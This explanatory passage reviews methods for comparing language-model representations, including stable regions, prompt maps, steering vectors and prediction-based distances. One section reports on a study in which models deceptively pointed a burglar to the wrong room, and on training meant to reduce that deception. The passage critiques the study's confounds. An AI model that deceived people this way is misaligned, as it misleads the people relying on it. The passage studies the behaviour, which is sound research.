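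The three languages sound very different, so similar-sounding words can't explain much of the match. Random drift in one person's scans can't explain it either, since the test used different people. But a tense scene is tense in all three languages and comes at about the same point in the story, so features that change slowly with the plot could support some of the prediction. Shifting each recording by a few minutes and computing the score again would give a useful baseline. This keeps the autocorrelation but breaks the link with the content, whereas shuffling individual scans would destroy both and make the real score look better than it should.

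### Shared organisation without a shared mechanism

A method can match human judgments or brain recordings without working the way people do. In the concreteness study, word2vec matched human choices best, but once trained it is only a lookup table, with no layers and no way to combine words into a sentence. A person picking the odd one out has to read three words, recall what they mean and compare them. The table can arrange the 40 nouns in partly the same way as a person without sharing any of these steps. In the 108-sentence study, VerbNet-CN had the highest within-group brain correlation of any method, but it applies hand-designed rules to GPT-4's labels and fixed word vectors, and nobody proposes that the brain works this way.

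Despite their differences, language models and people can end up with similar arrangements because people's writing reflects how they group things. Concrete and abstract nouns tend to appear near different words, so a model can learn the distinction from text alone, while a child can also learn it by handling objects. Matches with human data are reasonable evidence that models and people share some distinctions, as long as the stimuli rule out the mimic effect. Encoding models support a weaker conclusion, because their regression can give a large weight to a feature that takes up little of the activation space. A high brain score shows that the activations contain information that predicts the voxel's response, but not that the language model uses this information or that the brain computes it in the same way.

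We would also expect two systems that used the same mechanism to make similar mistakes, but in these studies models and people often don't. Models chose "rat" where most people chose "meow", and transformers placed sentences with swapped roles closer together than human raters did.

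## Interventions that test whether distance matters to the model

The distance between two activation vectors doesn't settle how differently a model treats the two texts, because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and ignore another. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the probability that the model answers "yes" depends only on the first:

$$p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4x_1}}.$$

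| Text | Activation | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| B | (−1, 0) | 0.02 |
| C | (1, 20) | 0.98 |

A and B are only 2 apart but get opposite answers, while A and C are 20 apart and get the same answer. Something similar happens in real models such as GPT-2, where zeroing the last-layer coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions.

To find out which distances matter, a researcher has to change an activation vector partway through the model, run the remaining layers on the changed vector, and see what happens to the output.

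### Moving step by step from one text to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this along the straight line between two prompts. They recorded the last token's vector after the first layer, $a$ for one prompt and $b$ for the other. Then they ran the first prompt again, but replaced $a$ with a point part of the way to $b$, using 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If $F$ gives the resulting vector after the last layer, the change in output is

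$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(a)-F(a+\alpha(b-a))\rVert.$$

If equal steps always had equal effects, $d(\alpha)$ would rise in a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, it didn't for three pairs of prompts that Janiak and colleagues considered dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in". The output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the areas around these flat stretches stable regions. For three similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust" rising from an old book, the line was nearly straight. They interpret this as both prompts lying in one region.

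If the output jumps, distance is a poor guide to how much it changes. For example, if the output follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-20(\alpha-0.5)})$, moving from $\alpha=0$ to 0.3 changes it by 0.02, while the shorter step from 0.4 to 0.6 changes it by 0.76, about 40 times as much.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models had sharper jumps. In the OLMo models, the curves were nearly straight before training and became sharper as training went on, so the models learn these regions. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

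The evidence that the regions correspond to meaning is weaker. It comes from six hand-written pairs, and in one of the "dissimilar" pairs, someone picks up the phone to call "her" or "him". These prompts mean almost the same thing, but the model's top next token is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". The regions may therefore correspond more to the predicted next word than to meaning. Also, after only one layer, the last token's vector can contain little information about the rest of the text. The jump could be the point where the model starts treating the vector as a different word, although Janiak and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that later layers behave the same way. They also divide each curve by its final value, so a straight line doesn't show how large the total change was.

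### Direction as well as distance

Later work measured how the effect of a small step depends on its direction. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses a matrix $G$ that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction at the model's current activation. For a small step $\delta$, the change in output is approximately

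$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta.$$

This change is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the yes-or-no example, $G$ has a single nonzero entry, $16\,p(1-p)$, for the first coordinate, so a step along the second coordinate has no effect anywhere. This entry is 0.28 at text A and 4 halfway between A and B, so the same small step along the first coordinate has about 14 times the effect at the halfway point.

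In 99 tests on 11 models, the measured change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the change the formula predicted. Step size alone can also predict the change well. In 303 tests, Picozzi removed single features from the activations of Pythia-410M. A feature's activity largely determines how far its removal moves the vector, and it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the change in output. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997.

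Direction mattered much more when the aim was to change one preference of the model and leave its other predictions alone. For the same change in the preference, paths that used ordinary distance accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much change in the output as paths that used $G$. The formula uses only the sensitivity at the starting point, so it becomes less accurate for larger steps and can't predict a sudden jump further along the line.

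### Turning one prompt's activations into another's

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested whether one fixed rule could convert the activations for a whole set of stimuli. They gave models the same stimuli with two different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" One set had 1,920 short stories that combined eight topics with eight emotions. They recorded the last token's vector at every layer of three language models and three models that also accept images. In the later layers, stimuli grouped by whichever property the instruction asked about.

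The researchers then fitted five kinds of map from a stimulus's vector under prompt A to its vector under prompt B. They fitted each map on four fifths of the stimuli and tested it on the rest:

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x+b$ | One shift for every stimulus |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | $b+c\,(x-a)Q$ | Turning, reflecting and resizing the whole cloud |
| Rotation and axis scaling | $b+(x-a)QD$ | Stretching each axis separately |
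| Affine | $b+(x-a)M$ | Any linear mixing of coordinates |
| Nonlinear | $b+g(x-a)$ | Curved changes, using a small neural network |

They scored each map $f$ by how much of the change between prompts it explained:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert X^B-f(X^A)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^B-X^A\rVert_F^2}.$$

Translation explained the largest share of the change, but even a translation that explains most of the change can miss the distinction between texts that the new prompt requires. Suppose two texts have the vectors (0, 0) and (2, 0) under prompt A, and (5, 0) and (5, 4) under prompt B. The best translation adds (4, 2), which gives (4, 2) and (6, 2). The sum of squared differences from the prompt B vectors falls from 50 to 10, so $R^2$ is 0.8. But prompt B separates the texts along the second axis, where the translated vectors have the same value. If later layers compute the answer from that axis alone, the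 translated vectors will produce the same answer for both texts.

To test the maps causally, the researchers ran the model on held-out stimuli under prompt A and replaced the last token's vector at one layer with its mapped version. They then measured how well the new geometry matched the categories in prompt B's task, and whether the model answered prompt B's question. For comparison, they also inserted the real vector from prompt B.

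RSA on Euclidean distances can't detect a translation, where the same vector is added to every activation, but a translation alone can change the model's answers. In one example, LLaVA-OneVision was asked whether there were people in a picture, and the target prompt asked how many. Adding one fixed vector at layer 22 changed "yes" to a number, which matched the reference answer for four of the five example pictures with people in them. Two sets of activations can therefore have identical pairwise distances and still lead the model to answer different questions because of a shared offset, which analysts often remove as a nuisance.

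When prompt A asked for the capital of France instead, translation changed "Paris" to "two", even for a picture with no people. Adding rotation and uniform scaling made the answers match the reference in five of seven examples. Qwen3-VL usually still answered yes or no after translation, and needed a more flexible map to produce a count. These examples are illustrative and don't give success rates. Averaged over models and datasets, the affine map was the first to nearly restore prompt B's geometry, and the answers improved as the maps became more flexible.

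Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine transformation approximates the effect of a prompt well. The experiment shows that a linear map can extract much of the information needed for prompt B's geometry from the activations under prompt A, but not that the model applies such a map. With thousands of coordinates, a fitted affine map could extract a story's emotion from its vector under prompt A and place it where it would appear under prompt B. Later layers can also still access the original text or picture through attention, so they may compute some of the information themselves, such as the number of people.

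A map fitted with a reworded emotion prompt worked almost as well for the original wording in most layers of Llama 3, so it wasn't specific to one phrasing. The maps transferred less reliably to different texts. When they were fitted on emotional stories and tested on passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less of the change in the deeper layers. The best simple description of a prompt's effect therefore also depends on the set of texts.

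### Training a model to shrink a distance

Researchers can also train a model to bring two vectors closer together, instead of replacing one. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) did this to reduce deception. They reasoned that a model might deceive less if it represented others more as it represents itself. The idea comes from neuroscience research that links empathy to overlap between the brain's responses to one's own experiences and to other people's.

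They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. One prompt says that "you" intend to steal an object and asks which room you would recommend to "yourself". Its partner replaces both with "Bob". Training then reduced the mean squared difference between the two activations at the output of one attention step:

$$L=\frac1p\,\lVert a_{\text{self}}-a_{\text{other}}\rVert^2.$$

In the test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want the expensive object in a house, and only the model knows which room it is in. When Bob asks where it is, recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception. In a separate scenario, Treasure Hunt, the model can mislead Bob during a hunt for something valuable.

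| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceptive answers after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure Hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Squared distance before, feed-forward layers | 0.107 | 0.527 | 0.593 |
| Squared distance after, feed-forward layers | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.315 |

These effects are large even though the training pairs don't state what is in either room or which answer is right. Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. On a general test of ability, Mistral's score hardly changed and the larger models' scores fell by about 5%. The models could still say where Bob believed an object was, with at least 95% accuracy on average, so they could still distinguish Bob from themselves.

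It is less clear that greater overlap between self and other caused the improvement. Gemma's average distance in the feed-forward layers didn't change, although its deceptive answers fell by more than 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention layers, where the average distance fell from 11 to 7.67. But that average includes the layer where training reduced the distance directly, so it is weak evidence that the change spread through the model.

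The squared distance can also fall because both vectors get shorter, even if their directions don't change. Multiplying both by 0.73 lowers it by 47%, the same drop as in CalmeRys, and leaves the cosine between them unchanged. Reporting the cosines and vector lengths would show whether this happened. Measuring the distance between unrelated prompts would also help, since training might have brought all the vectors closer together.

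Room order is also a confound in the test scenario. In the main template, the room with the cheap object always comes first and the room with the expensive one second, so a model that had only learned to name the second room would score 0% for deception. The seven main variants change Bob's name, the goal or the wording of the question, but keep this order. Reversing it in half the prompts would rule out this explanation. Another test could have Bob ask for the cheap object, so that a model could not appear honest by always naming the room with the expensive one.

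Even if the models became more honest, the self–other pairs might not be the reason. A control could apply the same training to pairs that replace "Alice" with "Bob". If deception fell as much, the drop would not depend mainly on bringing "you" and "Bob" closer together in activation space.

The paper's second experiment, on small game-playing agents, has a similar problem. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent follows the blue one. The "self" activation comes from an observation with the red agent out of sight, and the "other" activation from the same observation with the red agent in view. Reducing the difference between them therefore trains the blue agent to react less to the red one. The blue agent has to react to the red agent to lure it to the wrong landmark, so deception should fall whether or not the blue agent represents itself.

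Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simplified and suggest testing models that conceal their intentions over longer periods. Their results so far are better evidence that this training changes a model's answers in a set of similar scenarios than that it gives the model anything like empathy.

### When activation differences agree

Researchers can test more directly whether a direction matters by adding it to the activations as a steering vector and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why this works for some behaviours and fails for others. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

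For each question $i$, Braun recorded the activation at layer 13 twice, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the answer that didn't. The difference between the two activations is $\delta_i$, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of $\delta_i$ over 250 questions. He then added $s$ to the model's activations on 500 other questions and measured how much its preference between the two answers changed.

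Across the 36 sets, steering tended to have larger effects, and to push the model the wrong way on fewer questions, when the individual differences pointed in directions closer to $s$, as measured by average cosine. Steering also worked better for behaviours where the activations for matching and non-matching answers were well separated along $s$. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

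The average cosine needs a baseline, because each difference helps to determine $s$. If all $n$ differences have the same length and the average cosine between different ones is $\bar c$, the average cosine with $s$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\bar c}.$$

With 250 completely unrelated differences, this value is 0.06. It reaches 0.50 when the average cosine between the differences is only 0.25, so a value of 0.50 does not imply strong agreement.

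Agreement also makes the steering vector $s$ longer, because differences that disagree partly cancel in the average. If the differences have length 1, the length of $s$ equals its average cosine with them. Braun normally added $s$ at its full length, so behaviours with more agreement were steered more strongly. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much this contributes to the result. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because agreement also predicted whether steering moved the model in the right direction, which doesn't depend on the vector's length for small steps. The study covers only one model, so the relationship may differ in others.

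Braun also made steering vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, examples or a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. This can happen if the vectors share the part that affects the answer and differ elsewhere. In the yes-or-no example, adding (1, 0) or (1, 3) has the same effect on the answer, although the cosine between those vectors is only 0.32. A low cosine between two concept vectors therefore doesn't prove that they have different effects.

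### Comparing what models predict

Picozzi proposes comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the next token, instead of its activations. Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability of token $a$ after text $i$. The Fisher–Rao distance between texts $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij}=2\arccos\sum_a\sqrt{p_i(a)\,p_j(a)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the model makes identical predictions after the two texts and $\pi$ if the predictions have no possible next token in common. With two tokens, the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) are 0.28 from (0.8, 0.2) and 1.85 from (0.1, 0.9).

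Changing the coordinates of the hidden states doesn't change the distance if the later weights are adjusted to compensate, because the model's predictions stay the same. An analyst can also compare models with different vocabularies by applying representational similarity analysis (RSA) to their tables of distances.

Picozzi did this for ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that aren't transformers, on 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. The average Spearman correlation between tables was 0.88 for predictions, 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. Tokenization doesn't explain the agreement, since the correlation was 0.91 across tokenizers when he compared predictions of only the next byte.

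The higher score for predictions makes sense because training rewards all these models for predicting the same kind of text, but not for computing their predictions in the same way. Some of the gap may also come from the measure, because the activation scores use cosine distance, which a few large coordinates can dominate.

Picozzi also tested whether the shared geometry lets a linear classifier transfer from one model to another. Because two models' coordinates don't correspond, he described each prompt by its Fisher–Rao distances to a fixed set of reference prompts. These distances have the same meaning in every model. He trained a classifier on one model's distances and tested it on another's. It sorted new prompts into eight categories with 66% accuracy, compared with 72% within a single model and 12.5% for guessing.

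This is good evidence that the shared geometry contains usable information about a prompt's subject. But the lists come from predictions, so the test doesn't show that a classifier would transfer between the models' hidden states. The subject is also easy to recover from predictions, because it strongly affects which words are likely to come next.

The main drawback of comparing predictions is that it misses differences inside the model that don't affect the next token. "The Louvre is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" both lead to "Paris", so their distance would be close to zero, even though a model needs to distinguish the two buildings to continue the story. The two small networks that compute "exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is 1" in different ways would also look identical, although their hidden layers had an RSA score of −1.

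An analyst who wants to know whether two models behave alike may ignore these differences. They matter when the question is whether a model is keeping track of a fact it hasn't mentioned yet, or whether it produces honest and deceptive answers through different internal processes. Comparing longer continuations would recover only the part of this information that eventually appears in the text.
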